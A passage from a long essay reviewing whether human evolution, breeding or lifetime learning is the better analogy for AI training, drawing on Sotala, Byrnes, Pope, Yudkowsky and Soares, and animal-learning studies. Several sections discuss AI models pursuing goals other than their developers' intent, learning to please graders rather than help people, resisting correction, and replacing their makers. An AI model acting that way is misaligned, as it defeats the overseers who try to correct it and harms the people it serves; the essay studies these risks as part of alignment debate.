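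That margin has probably gone. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* puts the world average at almost 5 births per woman in 1950. Visic's *Fertility Rate by Country, 2026* gives the United Nations projection for 2026 as 2.23, with countries ranging from 5.84 in Chad to 0.76 in South Korea. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the true average is no higher than 2.19, because Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines recently had fewer births than the UN had assumed. They also put the global replacement level at about 2.2, since more children die young in poor countries. Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) quotes their conclusion that humanity is probably below replacement,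 which not even wars or pandemics had caused before.

Falling fertility doesn't yet threaten Cannell's verdict. The UN expects 1.8 children per woman by 2100, according to Università Cattolica (2025). If the rate then stayed at 1.8 with a replacement level of 2.1, each generation would be about 14 per cent smaller than the last, and humans would need about 60 generations to lose a ten-thousandfold lead. Over that time, selection would favour people who wanted more children. But the decline does count against the idea that human drives reliably keep pace with human power, because fertility has fallen most in countries where people have the most money and the most control over whether to have children. Whether selection can correct this depends on whether humans keep reproducing biologically for those 60 generations, and some of Cannell's readers expect them to abandon biology long before then.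 He won't count that prediction as evidence, because it hasn't happened.

### Selection for traits

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which Byrnes also reviews, Sotala argues that selection favours whatever traits are useful at the time, and that fitness is a number biologists calculate afterwards to measure how strongly it favours them. Dark wings helped peppered moths while soot covered the trees, and pale wings helped them again once the air was cleaner. On this view, selection favoured the moths' colour and did not separately favour fitness.

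He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 to choose from. For simplicity, one gene with a light and a dark variant controls their colour, and each moth carries two copies of the gene. There are 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark copies. The light variant therefore makes up 120 of the 200 copies (36 × 2 + 48), a relative frequency of 0.6.

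The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with the 75 per cent of mixed moths and 50 per cent of dark moths that look pale enough to him. Each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Copies carried | Moths | Chosen to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
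| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light variant now has 5,400 of the 8,000 copies, so its relative frequency has risen from 0.6 to 0.675. Each variant's fitness is the number of copies it passed on divided by the number it started with, which is 5,400 / 120 = 45 for the light variant and 2,600 / 80 = 32.5 for the dark one.

Sotala says it would be odd to describe the breeder as optimizing his moths for fitness. He was choosing pale moths, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 only reflect how strongly he preferred them. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a process selects has the highest fitness by definition. The same equations apply when birds do the choosing, so Sotala concludes that natural selection, too, optimizes for traits. It selected humans to enjoy sex, to want children and to protect them, among many other things, and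 most people still do all of these.

Sotala also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the link with reproduction broke when modern contraception arrived. He argues that people have always limited the size of their families. Drawing on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, he reports that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers want few children because they have to carry the small ones from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, while farmers can put children to work and have many more. Sotala infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it did. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor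 wanted children, so the other 78 per cent either had children or wanted them.

If Sotala is right, human history is mildly encouraging about AI. Humans sometimes put other things ahead of children because selection gave them many competing desires. An AI trained only to care about human values would have fewer competing desires, so it might stay closer to what it was trained for than humans have to what selection favored. Sotala offers this argument cautiously because he distrusts arguments by analogy in general.

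The evidence on infanticide refutes the simple claim that people wanted sex and children followed automatically, but it doesn't show that contraception changed little. One reader objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already borne the burden and danger of pregnancy, and that contraception has had huge effects wherever people have adopted it. The same reader brought up sperm banks again. Sotala replied that our ancestors had none, so selection had no chance to produce a desire to use them. That explains the behaviour without an "inner optimizer" that rebelled. But pessimists use the same explanation when they predict that AI will behave unexpectedly because it will meet things that were missing from its training.

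### Whether a shifting target matters

Sotala argues partly that evolution's target keeps changing, whereas developers can train an AI on one fixed goal from the start. A reader who agreed with most of his facts doubted that this makes a difference. In *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from rewards, the useful behaviour often changes too. A program that learns Go by playing against other programs may win for a while with a crude trick, until its opponents learn to counter it and it stops earning rewards. We would still naturally say that training selects for winning. Likewise, selection favours dark moths in sooty towns because birds overlook them there, rather than favouring colours at random.

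Sotala answered that what counts as winning in Go stays the same while tactics change, but selection can reverse itself completely. Bacteria that produce a poison and its antidote kill their rivals and take over. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't make it. Eventually making the antidote becomes wasteful too, and once bacteria stop making it, poison producers can invade again. Sotala thinks this looks more like rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

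Another reader made what seems to me the best point in the exchange.

When animals live first in the cold and then in the heat, selection favours long fur and then short fur. Throughout, it also favours the rule "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise", which some animals do follow. A rule that covered every possible environment would amount to maximizing fitness. Selection always favours every description that fits the cases so far, and a brain ends up with the simpler ones because complicated ones take too many resources to build and run. An AI trained on human values would likewise learn the simplest thing that matched those values in training.

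So calling the target a trait doesn't settle whether humans diverged from it. For AI, the description that matters is the one that matches what the developers want. Sotala's breeder wanted pale moths for their own sake, so he has succeeded if their descendants are pale. If he had instead wanted moths that nobody could see against his white wall, and later painted the wall black, the moths would still have the trait he selected but would no longer be hidden. Developers who reward helpful answers are usually in this second position, because they want the answers to do people good in situations that never came up in training.

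Sotala later separated two versions of the argument. He accepts the weaker one, that a behaviour can outlive its original purpose, so an AI trained to do one thing may stop doing what its makers intended when circumstances change. This version shows that there is a danger, but not that disaster is the default outcome. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect a catastrophic departure. The reader who had brought up Go replied that the argument had only ever needed the weaker version.

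### A designer called Ev

Byrnes answers both Sotala and Cannell with a story. A demigod called Ev designs humans in Africa 100,000 years ago, and wants each of them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them brains that can learn, and drives to guide the learning, such as pain from injury and pleasure from eating something sweet. She tests the design on a few groups, adjusts it and leaves. In 2025 she returns to see how humans are doing.

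Sotala could say that evolved drives still work, since people still like sugar and sex. Byrnes thinks an imagined designer of humans would still be amazed by how people behave now. Some people care deeply about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite the designer gave them, or hormonal birth control because they dislike how their reproductive systems were designed. The designer gave people a love of novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and they satisfy it by playing video games indoors. In the designer's test groups, people came close to maximizing their fitness without ever wanting to. People still don't want to maximize it. If they did, men would be offering their life savings to donate sperm. The absence of that desire matters much more now that people can remake their surroundings.

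In the story, Ev stands for the programmers who will build advanced AI, and Byrnes expects them to be similarly surprised once their systems can invent things. He grants that they can test their systems more thoroughly than she could, and that they needn't leave them unsupervised for 100,000 years. It's also unclear from the story how bad the surprises would be, since a designer could be astonished by video games without minding them.

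Whether Ev would mind depends on what she wanted, and Byrnes shows that her design doesn't reveal this. Suppose people replace their DNA with XNA, a substitute that makes them immune to cancer. Ev might be pleased if she wanted copies of any molecule that does DNA's job, but the change would be a catastrophe if she wanted DNA in particular. Either aim would have led her to design the same humans 100,000 years ago.

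Byrnes had made the same point about real evolution in a comment on Cannell's post. The history of life so far fits a process that rewards only physical copies of DNA, one that also rewards copies in accurate simulations, or one that rewards copies in any format that works like DNA. If people upload their minds to computers, they will score very well by some of these standards and zero by others. Cannell thinks it is obvious that the information matters, not the molecule. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their supplement, treat children without DNA as a sign that parents never cared about genes. The past is consistent with both readings. AI developers are better placed than either side because they can say what they wanted, although their training data may be just as ambiguous about it.

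### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around January 2026, argues that biology favours one reading. It distinguishes the *molecular gene*, which is a stretch of DNA, from the *Mendelian gene*, which is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. The post argues that selection acts on the Mendelian gene.

Its evidence is that animals make only about as much DNA as they need, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. An animal could duplicate its genome a few extra times in every cell with almost no extra resources, and this would greatly increase its fitness if selection favored copies of the molecule. But extra molecules don't increase fitness unless they lead to new individuals with the same traits.

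This weakens one of the arguments for divergence. Parents who would happily swap their child's DNA for sturdier machinery haven't necessarily stopped caring about passing on their genes in the Mendelian sense, because the child may still have its mother's nose and its father's temper. A fairer test would offer them a healthy, lovable child who inherited nothing from either of them. Adoptive parents accept something like this, and many love the child no less, but plenty of people go to great trouble to have a biological child. Parents' reactions would be more mixed than the near-universal delight the supplement predicts.

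The post goes further and concludes that most people are somewhat aligned with spreading their genes, since they want a future with many people like themselves in it. This desire is much weaker than wanting one's own traits to become as common as possible, and it doesn't lead anyone to donate to a sperm bank. The post also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, because people with other interests built the industrial civilization that feeds everyone. One commenter saw no way to test this. People can measure how many babies humans have, which the commenter judged to be far better than chance and far below the maximum. The commenter thought that whether to call this aligned was a matter of interpretation.

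The same post also objects that selection and training produce different things. Selection shapes a genome, which then has to build a brain that works in any environment its owner might be born into. No genome could reliably specify an adult who wants something as abstract as genetic fitness. Training has an easier task because it adjusts the "brain" itself, so evolution's failure is weak evidence that training will fail. The post still accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce something with other goals, but says evolution can show little more than that.

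### Breeding as the closer comparison

Animal breeding looks like a better comparison if the trouble with evolution is that nobody chose its target. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and *corrigibility* (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these humans carefully continued the programme, it might not break down until their descendants were far beyond current human abilities. His conclusion was tentative, and it still allows for an eventual breakdown.

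*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the comparison using dogs. Breeders chose which animals reproduced and what surroundings they lived in, much as AI developers choose training texts and rewards. Over about ten thousand years, dogs acquired smaller adrenal glands than wolves, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and people bred most of the exceptions for aggression.

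Dogs are good evidence that selecting for friendliness can produce a friendly animal, but much weaker evidence about what such an animal would do with great power. The same post imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with ideal owners, who play with them more and love them better than people ever did. Such dogs would have replaced their breeders while keeping the trait the breeders wanted. The post adds that breeders who raised the dogs' intelligence gradually would have time to notice and correct such tendencies, which again raises the question of how sudden the jump would be.

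According to the post, gradient descent has two advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each example. A dog's genome also has no room for a concept such as "what people want from a companion", whereas a language model can explain that concept in detail. The post includes the caveat that a model can understand what people want without wanting it, but developers can at least try to connect the two through training.

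One MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied to Christiano's suggestion with the example of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for coats that hide tigers from deer never stopped tigers from becoming bright orange, which is obvious to humans. Developers may have similar blind spots, and a model could develop in any direction that their tests don't cover. Even dog breeders, who at least know roughly what a dog is like when they start, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

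A critic answered that a model's untested behaviour is more likely to continue the pattern of its tested behaviour than to be arbitrary. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, even though they could represent far more complicated ones that fit equally well. The MIRI employee agreed that this tendency is real but thought it too weak to remove the problem. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee safety, since "please whoever is grading" may be a simpler pattern than "do what is good for people", and both fit the data whenever the graders judge well.

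## Lifetime learning as the counterpart of AI training

Byrnes, Pope and others think that AI training corresponds to the learning an animal does during its life, and that selection on genes corresponds to an earlier step, closer to writing the training software. Selection shapes an animal's genes, but the animal still has to learn, just as a puppy from a breeder still has to learn what a lead is and who feeds it. If this view is right, how people come to want things during their lives is the best human evidence about whether a model will pursue what its developers rewarded, and whether people spread their genes is much weaker evidence.

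### The genome as code

Byrnes set out the mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI about as versatile as a human mind. His AI example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning.

| Human intelligence | Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the program |
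| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

The genome determines which regions a brain has, how its synapses (the connections between neurons) change with experience, and which sensations feel good or bad. Training code similarly determines a network's layers, how its weights change, and what earns a reward. Neither the genome nor the code contains much knowledge of the world. A program learns which corridors are dangerous during training, as a child learns where the nearest river is. The trained program and the adult then use what they have learned.

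This table has no row for natural selection, and Byrnes puts the engineers who wrote the code in its place. Developers also let computers search for good settings, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. Byrnes agreed with a reader that such a search is parallel to evolution, but he thinks it does too little of the design work to support the analogy. Another reader cited a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search rediscovered a well-known reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, about as much as 13 letters of plain text. People wrote the rest of the program, probably thousands of lines, and deliberately made the range of options wide enough to include the known method.

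Byrnes also has a general reason to expect people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles behind it are fairly simple. A search that restarted the learner from nothing after every change, as evolution does with each baby, might need months per attempt. Byrnes expects that programmers would look at the first few results and start fixing the algorithm themselves.

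### Editing a genome and editing every weight

Natural selection changes genes, whereas gradient descent changes a model's weights directly. If a forager learns that a certain berry makes her ill, her synapses change but her genes don't, so her children don't inherit the lesson. Selection can only favour, over many generations, genes for brains that learn such things faster or dislike bitter tastes. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights the previous step produced.

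The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows. Byrnes compares it with the more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of the learning. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress the genome's small size. Byrnes later added that the number of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, because 100 trillion of them in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge after birth, even on very conservative assumptions.

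Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use this difference to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They grant that selection and gradient descent both repeatedly adjust something according to an objective, but see little other resemblance. Selection can influence motives only through genes, so its control over them is coarse. They compare selection to training a meta-algorithm, a program that in turn trains a neural network. They argue that the network's quirks would be hard to predict from the meta-algorithm's objective alone, but much easier to predict from the network's own objective and training data, both of which AI developers know.

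Human learning changes the connections that produce behaviour, so they consider it the closer parallel to gradient descent. They give the example of a person who grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, and who will very probably come to share that view. They conclude, "You do get what you train for," which reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth chapter.

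A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that developers can change every weight without controlling what each one does. Gradient descent changes them all by one short rule that would easily fit into DNA, and the genome likewise contains rules that change every synapse. In practice, the reader said, developers choose an objective on a hunch and see what works, so evolution's rules are, if anything, more elaborate.

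This is a good reply to the claim about weights, but it leaves out the data. Natural selection couldn't show a child thousands of examples of the behaviour it favoured and correct each attempt. Developers can do that with a model for any behaviour they can recognize. Their advantage shrinks when they can't tell good behaviour from bad, for instance when a model gives an answer none of them can check.

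### Two training runs

Pope applied the mapping to values in 2022. He gave roughly 60 per cent of the weight to evidence about how individual people acquire their values, 4 per cent to evidence about how evolution shaped human values, and the rest to fields such as economics and machine learning. He favoured evidence about individuals partly because it offers billions of cases, each a person who grew up with a slightly different brain and different experiences. He later moved much of the weight to machine learning.

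Pope's main objection to the usual story, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is that no human brain has lived in both the ancestral environment and the modern world. Pessimists often describe the first as humans' training and the second as their deployment, but ancestral foragers learned from scratch in one environment and modern people learn from scratch in the other. This is like using the same code to train two separate models on different data. Nobody would be surprised if the two models behaved differently. The worry about AI is that a single model might behave well in training and badly once it is in use, and a comparison between two models isn't an example of that.

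Yudkowsky describes contraception as a late break between human goals and reproduction. On this view, however, people who use condoms today are behaving as their own lives rewarded them for behaving. They grew up with condoms, and sex still triggered their inherited reward circuits whether or not a pregnancy followed. They did not learn to want children in the Stone Age and later abandon that aim. The mismatch is between those rewards and genetic fitness, and it was there from the start because, as Pope argues, selection could not attach a reward to the idea of fitness when no ancestor had that idea.

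Pope explains the modern taste for ice cream the same way. People eat it, their inherited reward circuits respond, and they come to want more of it. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use a trained model as the reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

A comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a rebuttal by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, explains why the human case would then be such weak evidence. Even if learning agents simply did what their training taught them, modern people would still behave very differently from their ancestors, because selection shapes behaviour only indirectly and each generation learns from different data. The commenter doesn't fully believe this hypothesis about agents, but the point doesn't depend on it. If a reassuring theory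 and an alarming one both make the observed difference 95 per cent likely, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

Contraception doesn't quite fit the division into two runs, though. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many women who had grown up without it were soon taking it. Each was a single learner who met something new after her upbringing. They took to it easily because they already knew they didn't want another child just then. Their existing wishes carried over to the new technology, which fits Pope's belief that learned values are fairly stable. That stability would not reassure developers whose model had learned the wrong values.

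Pope's distinction also depends on AI training ending before a model goes into use. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning all the time, as people do. Its developers would then be more like Ev, the demigod in his later story, although they could check on it much more often than she checked on humans.

### What survives of the divergence inference

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* concedes that natural selection differs from gradient descent but denies that the differences matter, because AI developers also seem to be using an outer process to produce an inner general intelligence. A reader of Byrnes's 2021 essay took a milder position, calling evolution a good analogy for how a trained system can end up with its own goals but a poor one for how people will build AGI.

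This reply is enough to defend the claim that divergence can happen, but not a forecast that it will happen by default. The genome's small size and the fresh start in each generation may be what made divergence so likely in humans, so anyone making that forecast has to show that gradient descent would produce the same result without these two features.

Byrnes offers a better comparison for that purpose, because it stays within the lifetime of a single brain. He distinguishes two ways in which human goals can go astray. In the first, evolution is the outer process and the whole brain is the inner one. In the second, the outer process is the brainstem, an old part of the brain that (in his simplified picture) calculates rewards, and the inner one is the learning algorithm in the neocortex. He worries more about an AI version of the second, which he says is a different problem but not an easier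 one.

Pope agrees that people don't simply pursue reward. He imagines a button that would maximally stimulate someone's reward circuits but also do something terrible, such as kill a member of their family. Most people wouldn't press it. Their experience of reward taught them to love particular people, and they now care about those people more than about the reward. This happens even though lifetime learning edits synapses directly, so the control argument can't by itself show that a learner will want whatever its training rewards.

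That preserves a form of the divergence inference, but one with less pessimistic implications than the evolutionary form. Pope says that someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to use great power to create a future without any. Such a person's values differ from the reward signal but are still recognizably connected to the experiences that produced them. If models learn in a similar way, developers might predict their values fairly well from the training data and still be wrong about particular cases.

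The weak point of the moneylending example is its assumption that models learn in a similar way. A commenter on Pope's *My Objections* essay argued that children raised among people who condemn moneylending pick up that value because humans have an evolved strategy for learning values from those around them. A system without that strategy might learn to predict exactly what its teachers would condemn and not care. Pope has accepted a related point, that a snake with human intelligence raised in human society would probably learn to value very different things because its reward circuits aren't like ours.

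In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. objects to the example for a different reason. Cultures have also taught people that extramarital sex is wrong, and plenty of people who learned this have had affairs. S.K. also cites Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy*, based on a real case, in which a man who hopes to marry a rich woman plans to murder the poorer one he has made pregnant. Upbringing may predict what people consider immoral much better than what they do when strongly tempted. Moneylending is an easy case because most people have no strong innate urge to charge interest. For AI, the hard cases would be those where training also rewards the behaviour that developers are trying to discourage.

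Another way to save the divergence inference is to reject the mapping between lifetime learning and AI training. Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks things up from the text in front of it while its weights stay fixed. A model halfway through a long task would then resemble a person born with certain drives who is still learning about the world. After gradient descent has ended, it might find a way to satisfy its drives without serving the goal it was trained for, much as condoms let people have sex without reproducing.

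Byrnes and one of his readers disagreed about whether in-context learning can achieve that much. A new bicycle mechanic gradually learns thousands of connected facts, such as what a loose chain looks like and how it feels to the rider. Byrnes doubted that a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could build up such knowledge without changing its weights. The reader saw no reason it couldn't write what it learned into an external memory and consult it later. Later language models, with their weights fixed, have done much longer and harder tasks than GPT-3 could, which supports the reader's view. The more a system learns without changing its weights, the better Buckman's mapping fits it and the less reassuring the two-training-runs argument becomes.

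### What bears on the jump

None of these arguments about reward and upbringing shows how quickly abilities will grow. If lifetime learning is the counterpart of training, the human leap is not a precedent for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because it took place over many generations rather than within a single brain. Pope attributes the leap to culture and expects no equivalent in AI.

A reader of *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* suggested adding a row at the top of Byrnes's table, which would give the leap a counterpart. The row compares genomes competing over millions of generations with software competing over thousands of days in an industry, where developers copy the code that works best and drop the rest. A sudden rise in human ability would then correspond to a sudden improvement across the AI industry, perhaps because someone finds a much better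 learning algorithm. This mapping is less useful for the divergence inference. It suggests that models may not pursue whatever makes software successful, such as sales or academic prestige, but people mainly fear that models won't do what their developers intend.

In 2023, readers of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* discussed one such improvement, language models that teach themselves. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at board games within days by playing against itself. One commenter thought that AI might take off quickly once language models could reliably teach themselves. Another replied that this would be abrupt only if the new method were suddenly much better than the old ones. This commenter saw no particular reason to expect that, since early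 versions already existed and would probably improve gradually.

Barnett and colleagues also expect gradual change. They reject Yudkowsky and Soares's sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to resist correction and a time when it could kill everyone. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find and fix problems. A reader, again citing human evolution, replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc worldwide. A middle range would help people fix problems only if it lasted long enough and the problems appeared during it.

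## Culture as the cause of the human capability jump

People who lived 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and intelligence as people today, yet none of them could write, farm or smelt iron. Something other than a better brain must explain most of the growth in human capabilities since then. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says this was culture, and he concludes that human history gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The essay won first prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, and two detailed rebuttals appeared that October.

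### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species, whose members learn throughout their lives through billions of small changes in their brains. A fox, for example, learns where the voles live, which farm keeps a dog and which pond dries up in summer. When she dies, this knowledge is lost and her cubs have to start again. They inherit only her genes, and selection changes the species' mix of genes very slightly from one generation to the next. Learning is faster than selection, but it starts over in each generation, so only selection makes lasting progress.

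Humans learn in the same way, but they teach some of what they know before they die. A child who hears from her grandmother which mushrooms are poisonous doesn't have to risk eating one to find out, and she has time to discover something her grandmother never knew. Pope compares this to a machine learning technique in which one model's output becomes high-quality training data for the next.

On this account, human capabilities jumped when what people learned began to accumulate across generations. The jump needed no sudden improvement in brains, which had always learned far faster than selection could change a genome.

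Pope thinks AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas natural selection in effect trained millions of small ones and deleted each of them. Developers usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so they throw away comparatively little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so even perfect reuse of their training would bring only a modest gain. Pope thinks that only a bizarre training set-up, which no sensible developer would choose, could repeat the human jump.

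### Pope's estimate of the speed of culture

To show how large the effect could be, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per person. He also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns is permanently added to human knowledge, which leaves about 120,000 updates. Selection makes one update in the same 20 years, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

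This sum counts updates, but different kinds of update can carry very different amounts of information. Selection acts on many genes in many individuals at once, while half a second of a person's experience may leave almost no lasting trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection adds 5 bits of information to the genome per generation and that each brain update adds a thousandth of a bit. The 120,000 surviving updates then add 120 bits, which makes culture 24 times faster than genetic change, not 100,000 times. Pope thinks each brain update probably carries more information than each update by selection, which would mean the sum underestimates culture's speed advantage, but he doesn't measure either.

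The sum also counts everything one generation passes on to the next as progress. Parents learned most of what they teach their children, such as their language, from their own parents. A village that handed down its language unchanged for a thousand years would have transmitted an enormous amount of information without adding any.

A bigger difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to other animals. By Pope's method, culture changes faster than genes in any species that passes on more than one part in 1.2 billion of what it learns. If apes passed on one part in ten million, their culture would change 120 times faster than their genes. Chimpanzees do pass on some of what they learn. Archaeological evidence shows that they have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*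 (2025). Yet no chimpanzee technology has advanced rapidly. Either chimpanzees pass on extremely little, or the number of surviving updates is a poor guide to how fast a culture advances.

Stone tools give a rough check on the human side. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps that ancient toolmakers needed. For comparison, they estimated what individuals can manage without inherited know-how, using the tools of other primates and experiments in which inexperienced people chipped flint. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges:

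| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After about 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The earliest tools are no more complex than the comparison cases, and tools from the middle period are only slightly more complex. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

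This supports Pope's claim that accumulated learning made the difference, but not his figure. If culture had run 100,000 times faster than genetic change from the start, one generation of culture would have matched 100,000 generations of selection, or two million years. Instead, the most complex toolmaking sequences took hundreds of thousands of years to go from 7 steps to 18. Toolmaking is only one part of culture, and controlled fire and wooden buildings appeared in the same period, but nothing in the record looks like two million years of progress every 20 years. Pope's estimate may fit the modern world much better than the Stone Age.

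One reason for the slow start may be that small groups lose skills. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a review of explanations of human evolution, points out that in theories based on culture, skills accumulate faster than they are lost only in large, dense, well-connected populations. The online encyclopedia OECS gives Tasmania as the best-known example of loss. People there lost complex tools, probably because too few skilled toolmakers remained for others to learn from. Abilities can therefore rise or fall a long way while brains stay the same. That agrees with Pope, but it makes the arrival of culture look less like a one-time change.

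A reader of one of the rebuttals dated the real jump in human capability to about 12,000 years ago, when farming began. By then *Homo sapiens* had existed for almost 300,000 years, mostly as hunter-gatherers whose tools improved gradually. If this date is right, our ancestors had been passing on accumulated knowledge for more than half a million years before the jump, so passing on knowledge can't by itself explain why the jump happened when it did.

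### The exploding cars

Pope illustrates his conclusion with a story about engineers trying to build stronger cars. Someone warns them that the cars will start exploding once they are powerful enough. None of the engineers' prototypes has exploded, but cars made by another company, EVO-Inc., did. The engineers discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this except not to use landmines. Similarly, Pope says, once we know what caused the human jump and that AI development lacks it, evolution doesn't even illustrate what might happen with AI.

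In his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz objects that hardly any historical comparison would meet this standard. He argues that if a company with landmines for hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, we would learn something important about companies. He also asks readers to imagine that civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone who saw that history would surely worry less about AI, he argues, so the actual history must be a reason to worry at least somewhat more.

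Pope answered in the comments that Soares's argument works only if the human jump was likely if optimizers in general tend to produce jumps, and unlikely if they don't. Pope thinks culture made the jump almost certain in either case, so the jump isn't evidence for or against a general tendency. He considers Mowshowitz's imagined history close to impossible.

Pope's logic is sound, but it requires near-certainty about what caused the human jump. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure of his explanation and thinks that, if it is wrong, a jump had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening without a general tendency toward such jumps. The chance of a human jump without the tendency is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the tendency would have made a jump certain, someone who initially gave it a 50 per cent chance of existing should raise that to about 58 per cent. Someone only 30 per cent sure of Pope's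 explanation should raise it to about 73 per cent. The human jump is therefore stronger evidence about AI for people who are less sure of his explanation.

### Animals that pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit thinks nobody understands culture's role in the jump well. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), he calls Pope's version of evolutionary history something between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to affect the next generation besides their genes. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, hormones reach an embryo in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Such channels are so useful that evolution has found them repeatedly. Kulveit therefore finds it suspicious that an enormous benefit from them would have gone unused until humans appeared.

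Kulveit gives the example of mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way, which he considers a massive capacity for learning by imitation. This shows that a monkey's brain registers what others are doing, but not how much the monkey learns from it.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed food. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. None managed this in three months, although about 75 balls always lay close to the box. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Fourteen others learned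 the skill, each after watching a successful chimpanzee at least nine times, though another watched 406 times and never learned it.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested bees on a two-step puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could move a red tab and reach sugar water. No untrained bee opened the box in 12 days, or 24 days for one of the colonies. Even the demonstrators learned only after the researchers temporarily put a reward under the blue tab. But five of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without the extra reward.

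These results contradict Pope's claim that everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and they support Kulveit's view that ways to pass on information without the genome are common. They don't rule out a weaker version of Pope's argument, in which animals pass on some learning but too little to build on. In both experiments, people invented the trick and taught it to the first animal. The studies tested whether a skill can spread but didn't test whether later learners improve it.

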